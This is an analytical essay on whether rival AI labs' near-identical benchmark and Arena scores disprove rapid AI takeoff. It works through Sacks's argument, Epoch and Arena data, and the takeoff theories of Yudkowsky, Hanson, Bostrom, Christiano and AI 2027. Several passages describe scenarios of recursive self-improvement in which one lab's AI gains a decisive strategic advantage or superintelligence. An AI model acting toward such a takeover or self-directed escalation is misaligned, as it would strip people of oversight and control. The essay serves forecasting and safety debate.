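# What similar capabilities at rival AI labs do and do not show about AI takeoff

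## What is the argument from rival labs' similar scores?

The leading artificial intelligence companies release models that score close together on standard tests, and the top scorer changes often. Several commentators infer that AI is not undergoing runaway self-improvement, since a company whose AI was doing so would, they reason, have pulled far ahead of its rivals. Their argument is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether a takeoff will come, how long it would last and how many companies would take part.

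David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the inference in a post on X on 9 August 2025. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning predictions of a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, "leaving others in the dust", and soon become a superintelligence. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took his main point to be that fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

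### The idea Sacks was attacking

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that this machine "could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. People now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

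*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critical paper by a philosopher, describes the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Neither this claim nor Good's definition mentions competing companies, so someone could accept both and still expect five firms to go through the intelligence explosion at the same time.

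The idea of a lone winner is part of a more specific scenario that people in the field call "foom". *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement* describes a superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's that is wholly unprepared for it. The essay calls this scenario broadly plausible, but reports that most AI safety researchers now place it between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". So Sacks was attacking a real prediction, but many of the people he called doomers had already dropped it.

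### Who makes the argument

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, a model that solves 400 of 500 programming problems scores 80%.

Sacks's evidence was that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept leapfrogging each other with new versions, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He also saw models specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, where he would have expected a single model to become good at everything. He counted five major American companies competing at the frontier but didn't name them. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, listed eight firms he might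 have meant. This matters a little because how close "the leading labs" are depends on which ones are counted.

Sacks hedged, and replies to him often leave the hedge out. He wrote, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and near the end he said there was no guarantee that the situation would continue. He described only a commercial way for it to end, in which investment dries up and the market shrinks to a few players. He did not discuss whether the technology itself might start to behave differently. He left the AI post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). His general outlook seems to have changed little. In September 2026 he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

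Sacks borrowed part of the case from Balaji Srinivasan, a technology entrepreneur. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan observes that "many models from many factions" have converged on similar capabilities, with no huge lead for the best one. He concludes that people should expect a balance of power among humans working with various AIs, and no single dominant system. In this argument, he infers how power will be spread later directly from how capability is spread now, without considering self-improvement. He also gives other reasons for thinking AI is constrained, including that every query costs money and that people must write the prompts and check the output, but he allows that someone may overcome these limits.

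The economist Tyler Cowen reposted Sacks's text in full on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was "quite pleased" with OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, but said it did not indicate that the more extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian, were right, "quite the contrary". He found the replies under Sacks's post rather unconvincing.

In the spring of 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam counted how often the lead had changed. *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* reports that the title of most capable model on benchmarks changed hands 14 times in 12 months among four companies. That is about once every four weeks, and the rate rose to once a week between mid-November and mid-December 2025. Naam also made a point that is missing from Sacks's post, which is that no AI company had demonstrated that a lead in capabilities, market share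 or usage "can be translated into faster progress". This point is more directly relevant to the mechanism behind takeoff than similar scores are. If better AI does the research that makes AI better, the company with the best AI should improve fastest, and Naam saw no sign of that. But he reports only that nobody has demonstrated the effect, and a modest advantage in speed would be hard to see from outside in a year with 14 changes at the top.

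The most careful version of the argument is in Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which weighs a future with one all-controlling AI against a future with many. Millidge takes the narrow gaps between competitors as a sign that self-improvement probably doubles capability too slowly for a leader to pull far ahead before its rivals reach comparable capabilities. Millidge also draws on other considerations, including diminishing returns to intelligence and physical limits on hardware, and presents the conclusion as probable.

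### The premises

Stripped down, the argument that Sacks makes looks like this:

1. If AI were improving itself rapidly at one company, that company's best model would soon be far ahead of every other company's.
2. If one model were far ahead, rivals would not score close to it on benchmarks, and no rival would pass it with its next release.
3. Rivals do score close to the best model, and they do pass it.
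4. So AI is not improving itself rapidly at any one company.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. The first line holds only if the company's gains stay inside the company. If rivals can copy an advance within weeks, a company could be improving itself quickly and still have rivals with similar capabilities. The second line holds only if the benchmarks are hard enough to register a large difference and companies release their best models soon after training them. The third line is a matter of measurement.

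The conclusion is narrower than what Sacks and Srinivasan want. It covers the present, and it covers one company acting alone, whereas "the Doomer narratives were wrong" is a verdict on a forecast. To get from one to the other, they need a further premise:

5. If rapid self-improvement were ever going to put one company far ahead, the gap would already have begun to open.

Neither of them defends it, and it fits poorly with Sacks's own remark that things could change. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also summarises the standard story as one in which AI becomes godlike almost at once after it "reaches a certain threshold of capability". That story gives no reason to expect a widening gap while every company is still below the threshold. The absence of a widening gap at this stage is therefore a poor test of the story, even if the story is wrong.

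### Four conclusions that get run together

People who argue about the closeness of the labs move, often within a paragraph, between claims that need quite different support:

- No lab has a large lead now.
- Self-improvement has not begun.
- Self-improvement will not be fast when it comes.
- Self-improvement will not stay inside one lab.

The claim that no lab has a large lead is close to a direct observation, because we can measure the gaps between labs' scores. It still requires judging what counts as "large" and whether released models represent what the labs have.

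Whether self-improvement has begun depends heavily on what the speaker means by it. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help to make better models (METR, 2026). Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, or for a loop that runs without humans. The two researchers stopped using it as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

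Self-improvement has begun by the loosest definition. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Naam, though sceptical, begins his later essay by saying that AI is already helping to improve itself. By the strictest definition, self-improvement has not begun, because people still direct the work. The benchmark table is the same under either definition, so similar scores cannot settle whether self-improvement has begun.

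The claim about speed is a forecast, and people who follow the same labs disagree sharply about it. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses "fast takeoff" to mean a surge to superintelligence "in a year, months, or even days", and he doubts that the evidence points to one soon. His main reason is an estimate that the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. This argument is separate from the one about lead changes and could succeed even if that one failed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He thinks automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year. His forecast doesn't require any lab to be far ahead today.

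"Fast" can also describe more than one kind of growth. The abstract of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes growth that approaches infinity at a finite date from growth that is faster than exponential but never does so. It describes the first kind as harder to achieve than recent economic models had implied. Evidence against the first kind doesn't rule out the second, which could still be very fast by any ordinary measure.

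Srinivasan and Millidge mostly care about whether self-improvement will stay inside one lab, because that decides who holds power afterwards. The answer depends partly on how fast takeoff happens. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind when the leader's takeoff starts. The rival would have plenty of time to follow if the takeoff lasted two years, but none if it lasted a week. Today's scores help estimate how far behind the rival is, but not how long the takeoff would last.

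The first claim could be true while others on the list are false. Sacks could have written his August 2025 post if several labs were speeding up together, level with one another, in the early part of a fast takeoff. He could also have written it if the labs were going to stay level for years, with only weak feedback, until one of them crossed a threshold and pulled far ahead.

### How much can an observation show?

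The argument relies on the likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbour has gone away for a fortnight. She walks past at nine on a winter evening and the windows are dark. If the neighbour is away, the windows will be dark on nine evenings in ten, because a lamp on a timer sometimes comes on. If he is at home, they will be dark on one evening in ten, when he goes to bed early. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. To update, she multiplies the odds she started with by the ratio:

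odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

If she began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the odds are now nine to one that he is away.

At noon, the windows look dark on 19 days in 20 if her neighbour is away and on 18 days in 20 if he is at home, since few people need a lamp then. The ratio is 19/18, or about 1.06, so seeing dark windows barely changes her odds that he is away. A ratio of exactly 1 would not change them at all. Dark windows at noon are consistent with his being away, but they are very weak evidence of it because they are almost as likely when he is at home.

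In the evening case, the neighbour might also be living at home but working night shifts. His windows would then be dark at nine about as often as if he were away, so seeing them dark would not help her tell those two possibilities apart. It would be strong evidence only against his being at home with ordinary hours. If she had grouped both schedules together as "at home", she would have ruled out night shifts without good reason.

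Sacks's "shouldn't be possible" amounts to saying that one of these probabilities, the chance of seeing companies leapfrog each other under a rapid takeoff, is close to zero. Dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous ratio, so if he were right, a few months of leapfrogging would nearly settle the question. He may well be right about a rapid takeoff that is already under way at one company, with the gains staying there. But if a takeoff has yet to start, leapfrogging now could be about as probable as it would be if no takeoff ever came. The ratio would then be near 1, and leapfrogging would be almost no evidence either way. In Cowen's comment on GPT-5, "does not indicate" fits a ratio near 1, but "quite the contrary" requires a ratio well above 1, and his post gives no argument for that stronger claim.

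A long run of observations can also be weak evidence. Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so fourteen ratios of exactly 1 give a combined ratio of 1. Fourteen noon walks at 19/18 each would give about 2.1, less than a quarter of the ratio from the neighbour's windows on one winter evening. Naam's 14 lead changes aren't independent, since a single cause, such as companies copying each other's methods, could explain most of them. Their weight as evidence depends on how often the lead would change under each kind of takeoff and under no takeoff.

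## How close are the leading labs, and how often does first place change hands?

The argument's third premise is that rivals score close to the best model and keep passing it. Anyone can check this against public data, but the result depends on the measure. In a ranking based on users' votes, four companies were nearly tied in March 2026. On a scale based on benchmark scores, a model that one of those four released in April was about ten months behind the leader by June.

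### Ratings from votes

Arena, which began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by asking people which answer they like better. As Willison (2025) describes it, a user submits a prompt, two randomly selected models answer anonymously, and the user picks a favourite. Arena then gives each model a rating, chosen so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other. The scale works like chess ratings:

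share of votes A wins against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes. A lead of 100 points gives the better model 64% of them, and a lead of 25 points gives it just under 54%. Someone who tried both models a few times would be unlikely to notice a 25-point difference. Arena can detect it because it has millions of votes.

Arena occasionally changes its method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from a new kind of session in May 2026. It found that users in these sessions favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to, and it now corrects for both biases.

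In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. By the rating formula, users would have preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's 53% of the time. The Index puts two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in the same top tier, but they were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic, so only four companies were within 25 points of the lead. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points, enough to win 76% of votes between the two.

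The Index also reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. A percentage is an odd way to express a difference between ratings, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, even though each predicted vote would stay the same. The difference was 39 points, which means users would have preferred the American model 56% of the time.

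### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, doesn't use votes for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It takes scores from more than 50 benchmarks and looks for the set of capability values that best explains all of them at once. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is then:

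score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model with capability 150 scores 50% and a model with capability 155 scores 73%. Models with capabilities of 170 and 175 score 98% and 99%. The same five-point gap in capability produces a difference of 23 percentage points between the first two models but only about one between the second two, so a test that is nearly too easy does little to distinguish strong models. Epoch's fit accounts for this and relies more on tests that separate the models.

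Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

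The frontier on this scale rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI divides the record at September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, or one point about every 26 days, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. The rise has been linear, which means the frontier sped up once and then held its pace, at least until the middle of 2026.

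### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI has also worked out how long each model stayed at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it at the end of February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

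The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as a lead that had "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch counts models rather than companies, so a company that beats its own best model counts as a new leader. The scores Epoch published with the analysis show far fewer handovers between companies. After o1 took the lead in December 2024, OpenAI held first place up to June 2026 except for about three weeks in the spring of 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led, and about three weeks that November and December, when Gemini 3 Pro led. That makes four changes of company in 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's count of 14 in 12 months unless he used a different scale or rule.

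A company pulling further ahead of its rivals would also replace the leading model every few weeks, each time with another of its own. A new leading model is therefore evidence against a runaway lead only when it comes from a rival, which happened about once every four or five months on this index.

OpenAI's leads were often tiny. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and the two models scored 0.3 points apart on Epoch's index, about a week's progress. In June, the Pakistani news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch regularly recalculates the index with more data, and GPT-5.5 Pro is now ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Both differences are well inside the margin of error, so it is fairer to say that OpenAI and Anthropic were level in June 2026 than that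 either led.

GPT-4's lead, the largest on record, came before AI did much of the work of AI research. So a company can get a year ahead of everyone else without self-improving AI, and then lose the lead.

### How far behind the followers are

For takeoff, the time lag matters more than the gap in scores, because it determines whether a rival could catch up before the leader's takeoff ends. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure this lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current score. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same pace, and the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader is improving faster. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because measuring the forward-looking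 lag requires a forecast.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag came in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

The lag seems to have shrunk since. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2 on the ECI. The best American score had risen more than a point above that in December 2025, so the lag was about five months by Epoch's method. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for it, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

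The forward-looking estimate is less favourable to the Chinese labs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and scaling01's trend lines imply that Chinese models will reach its level in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The backward-looking lag was not growing up to July 2026, but the trend lines imply that it will grow. They are based on a small number of models, so one strong Chinese release could change them considerably.

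The lag is much shorter on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks. There, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and it doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 thinks the index is a good guide to everyday usefulness. That may be right, but the index could still make a follower look closer than it would on the hardest problems.

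Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI also found that the best of these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up slightly from three months in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. The gap in the AI Index's ratings has widened again too. The best closed model's lead fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026.

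Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese and open-weight groups are largely the same models. The difference between the four-month open-weight lag and the seven-month Chinese average therefore doesn't show that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Chinese ones. Epoch used a more lenient rule for the open-weight lag, under which a model has caught up once the older leader is no longer *significantly* better. If the model must score higher, the open-weight lag rises from four months to six. The average gap was eight points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

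### Have Chinese models ever led?

Stanford HAI reports that the United States and China have swapped first place several times since the beginning of 2025, while Epoch reports that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. These claims contradict each other if both are about general capability.

The Index's example is DeepSeek-R1, which it describes in one place as having briefly matched the top American model and in another as having surpassed it. In its own figures for February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was practically tied with o1 but not ahead, at 1,400 to o1's 1,405. With that gap, DeepSeek-R1 would have won 49% of the votes between them. On the ECI, the same two models were about three points apart, or two to three months of progress.

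Arena and the ECI probably disagree mostly because they measure different things. Arena's users mostly bring everyday requests, and once two models both handle those well, people choose between them on tone, length or layout. The ECI gets most of its information from problems hard enough that some models fail. A Chinese model can therefore be as pleasant to talk to as an American one but months behind it at difficult mathematics. Hard problems are the better guide to takeoff because AI research consists of them, so Epoch's account deserves more weight. By that measure, the American labs have been ahead throughout.

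Arena and the ECI differ even more on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was among the leaders only on Arena. In March 2026 its best model was second on Arena, eight points behind Anthropic's. Grok 4.3 Beta, which xAI released in April, scored 148.9 on the ECI, below the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta. OpenAI had passed that score with GPT-5 in August 2025.

### The standings in late 2026

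The table gives the score of each company's best listed model. The March ratings are from Stanford HAI, and the June ECI scores are from Epoch AI. The 22 November scores are from Arena (2026) for everyday chat and from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for coding work by AI agents. A dash means the company had no model in the top 15.

| Company | Chat, March | ECI, June | Chat, November | Coding, November |
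|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 161.0 | 1,507 | 1,487 |
| Google | 1,494 | 155.1 | 1,527 | 1,327 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 161.3 | – | 1,313 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 148.9 | – | – |
| Meta | 1,335 | 154.6 | 1,512 | – |
| Best Chinese model | 1,464 | 153.2 | – | – |

In chat, Google now has the top three places with versions of Gemini 4, and Meta and Anthropic are within 20 points of it. OpenAI and xAI, two of the four companies in the March cluster, have dropped out of the top 15. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena's data, still listed an xAI model fourth and an OpenAI model sixth. By July neither company had a model in the top five, according to MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026). Meta's rating had been flat for about a year when the AI Index came out, but it is now second among the companies.

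The leading labs were close in March and are close in November, but they are different labs. People who say the leading labs are close tend to choose the group after seeing the scores. When a company falls behind, another takes its place in the group, which looks as close as before. With enough companies competing, a few will nearly always be near the top, even if others are falling steadily further behind.

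The best Chinese chat model is probably about as far behind the leader as in March. No Chinese model made the top 15, where the lowest rating was 1,493, but MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was rated 1,481. The best Chinese model therefore trailed the leader by between 34 and 46 points, compared with 39 in March.

Chat ratings have changed very little in these months. Claude Opus 4.6 led in March with 1,503 and still had 1,503 in November, one point above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest large model. On the coding index, Fable 5.2 was first and Opus 4.6 was not in the top 15. It seems much more likely that everyday chat no longer gives a better model much chance to stand out than that Anthropic has made no progress on conversation since February. The chat ranking is therefore a weak basis for claims about takeoff.

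Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a clear lead on the coding index. It scored 160 points above Google's best model, whose score is preliminary, and 174 above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Arena calculates the index from real working sessions, including whether the model completed the task, how often the user had to correct it and how reliably it used the command line. The index isn't based on head-to-head votes, so the formula for chat ratings can't convert these gaps into win rates, but they are far larger than the gaps between the companies ranked below Anthropic.

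Part of this lead comes from spending more on each task. A typical task cost $33 and took an hour with Fable 5.2, while it cost $5.53 and took 19 minutes with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, at $8.60 a task, was 53 points ahead of Google's best model. On task completion alone, Anthropic's best model led Google's by 43 points and OpenAI's by 48. Other indexes may rank the companies differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index when OpenAI released it in November.

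Even so, Anthropic has been improving faster than its rivals for some time. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's were rising by 14. Anthropic's best model was nearly six points behind GPT-5 in August 2025 and level with OpenAI's best in June 2026. If Anthropic is still improving faster, the trend that closed this gap will now be giving Anthropic a lead, and the November coding results could be an early sign of that. They could also mean only that Anthropic released a very large model a few months before its competitors released theirs.

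## What do theories of takeoff predict about rival labs?

Sacks's first premise was that a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would soon have a model far ahead of everyone else's. He thought believers in rapid takeoff had predicted this. They had written about competitors, some of them before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some expected a single winner and others didn't, but none of the main texts describes a leader pulling far ahead before AI does much of the work of improving AI.

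### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It keeps its improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. UberTool closely resembles the company Sacks had in mind, but Hanson invented it because he doubted that one could exist. He compared it to the real work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early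 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because it could redesign the system doing the research. Science and technology have sped up over the centuries, but the human brain has stayed the same. He expected "the real FOOM" to come "when the AI becomes smart enough to do AI theory", though he allowed that a cruder kind of self-improvement might get it to that point. Hanson objected that a few weeks was far too short. Yudkowsky answered that a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week.

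Yudkowsky also argued that the gains would stay in one project. AI programs in 2008 had so little in common that a programmer writing a new one almost never imported what an older one had learned. He expected AIs with different designs to have the same trouble exchanging knowledge, and even more trouble exchanging improvements to their own code, so each project's improvements would build up inside that project. He made this conditional on projects remaining as incompatible as they were then.

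Hanson expected the incompatibility to fade. He wrote that new technologies start out in many styles and then converge on a few standard designs, after which competitors can easily use each other's ideas. He also listed factors that determine how far the best firm in any industry leads the rest. Leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, and it is wider when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. With more competitors, the best firm beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. So a crowded field would produce some clustering at the top even if no lab's AI were improving itself.

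Hanson thought AI might bring very fast growth, and that the whole AI sector might grow very quickly if developers shared standards and content, but he found it "pretty hard to imagine one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". He said the real sticking point was whether one project could pull that far ahead, a question the two of them called locality. He thought the answer depended on how many powerful design insights were left to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over.

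Hanson's view on locality has held up better than Yudkowsky's so far. Yudkowsky based his argument on incompatibility between AI systems, which has largely disappeared now that the leading labs all train large neural networks of broadly similar design. A lab could still keep its gains to itself through secrecy, but that is a different argument, and a weaker one if staff and ideas move between companies. Hanson's record is mixed on other points. He expected software copies of human brains to arrive before hand-built AI, and he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have come much closer to doing that than he expected, but they did it by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his claim that AI would need to inherit human knowledge on that scale.

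### Bostrom's comparison of two lengths of time

During the debate, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's takeoff was much shorter than the lead one team usually has over another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom centred his analysis in *Superintelligence* (2014) on the same comparison, between how far the second project is behind the first and how long the takeoff lasts. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together and none will have an overwhelming lead. If its length is intermediate, either outcome is possible.

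Bostrom estimated the gap between projects from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb 49 months after the United States did. The gap was about one month for human spaceflight and about 60 months for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical.

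Today's leading AI labs are at the short end of that range. So a book that treats a runaway leader as a serious possibility, published eleven years before Sacks's post, gave readers reason to expect rivals to be only months apart when a takeoff began. The gap of months between today's labs can therefore hardly refute that possibility.

Bostrom also explained how a modest lead could turn into a decisive one. He calls the moment when an AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined the "crossover". Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and another three months to get from there to a strong superintelligence. A rival follows the same path six months later:

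| Months since the leader reached human level | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Three months before crossover | Reaches human level |
| 9 | Crossover | Six months before crossover |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Three months before crossover |
| 15 | Three months past superintelligence | Crossover |

The rival is always six months behind, and nobody has slowed it down, but the lag matters far more once progress is fast. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill. The distance between them grows when the front rider starts down the other side while the second is still climbing.

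He thought the gap between the leader and its followers could either narrow or widen. Followers can save effort by copying the leader, but a lab that falls too far behind may no longer understand or be able to use what the leader is doing. An AI system that did its own research would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire. Copying among today's labs is therefore only a partial guide to copying during a takeoff.

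### Gradual takeoffs and leaders

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published an influential essay on takeoff speeds in February 2018. He expected a "slow takeoff", meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this would be much faster than the world economy has ever grown, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

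Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one. He argued that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world, someone will build a slightly less capable one with almost as large an effect. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. AIs that are mediocre at it will come before AIs that are good at it, so people should see research speed up before it explodes. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later review of the dispute, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

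Christiano's argument is more about the world as a whole than about how companies rank. He objected to picturing a world much like 2018's "except that someone is about to get a decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to take control of the world. If useful but weaker AI comes first, other companies have time to react and invest, which makes a lone winner less likely. But his definition doesn't rule one out, because a single company could own most of the AI that makes the economy double.

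The word "slow" has misled many readers of this debate, because a "slow" takeoff can still take only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The review describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A rival seven months behind would have time to go through much of that transition alongside the leader, but its lag might still be a serious disadvantage in the final year.

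In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could win even if takeoff is gradual. He was disputing the common view that other projects will always be only slightly weaker than the leader and will band together against it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. A lone winner after a gradual takeoff therefore seems to be a real possibility, but one without much established support.

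Kokotajlo later helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that the group presents as its best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI, based on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of the other companies in late 2025. In early 2026, several competitors' public models match or beat OpenBrain's, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better one. OpenBrain's AIs then take over more and more of its research, and by the end of 2027 it has superintelligence. A Chinese competitor keeps up partly by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

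This scenario, one of the best-known accounts of a rapid takeoff, includes close rivals and leapfrogging releases. It was published four months before Sacks wrote that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff.

### How fast, and how many labs?

The speed of takeoff and the number of labs that take part are separate questions, and the authors combine their answers in different ways.

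| | How fast? | How many labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weeks or less, once AI can do AI theory | One |
| Hanson, 2008 | A transition of several years to much faster growth | Many, growing together |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably fast or medium | One if fast, one or several if medium, several if slow |
| Christiano, 2018 | Probably years | Not specified, but a lone winner is less likely |
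| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Under a year from superhuman programming to superintelligence | One leader, with rivals months behind |

Yudkowsky's view comes closest to Sacks's first premise. In his scenario, a company whose AI was taking off today would leave the others behind within weeks. Hanson would reject the premise because he expected any rapid growth to spread across the whole sector. Bostrom would accept it for a fast takeoff, but for a slower one his answer would depend on the length of the lag between labs.

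None of these theories implies that the gap between labs would already have begun to open, which is the premise missing from Sacks's argument. Bostrom's example contradicts this premise, because the leader is only months ahead until shortly before it wins.

The shorter the takeoff, the smaller the lead needed to decide it. In June 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were about eight days of progress apart on Epoch's index. If that lead was real, it would be enough to decide a takeoff that lasted less than a week, as in the more extreme versions of Yudkowsky's view. Labs that look equal on every available measure can therefore still be too far apart to take off together.

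### The threshold reply

Someone who believes in fast takeoff therefore has an easy answer to Sacks. They expect labs to diverge once AI can do AI research, and no lab has reached that point, so similar scores are no surprise. Yudkowsky named AI theory as the turning point in 2008, and Bostrom gave his crossover a similar role in 2014, so this answer wasn't made up afterward to explain the scores.

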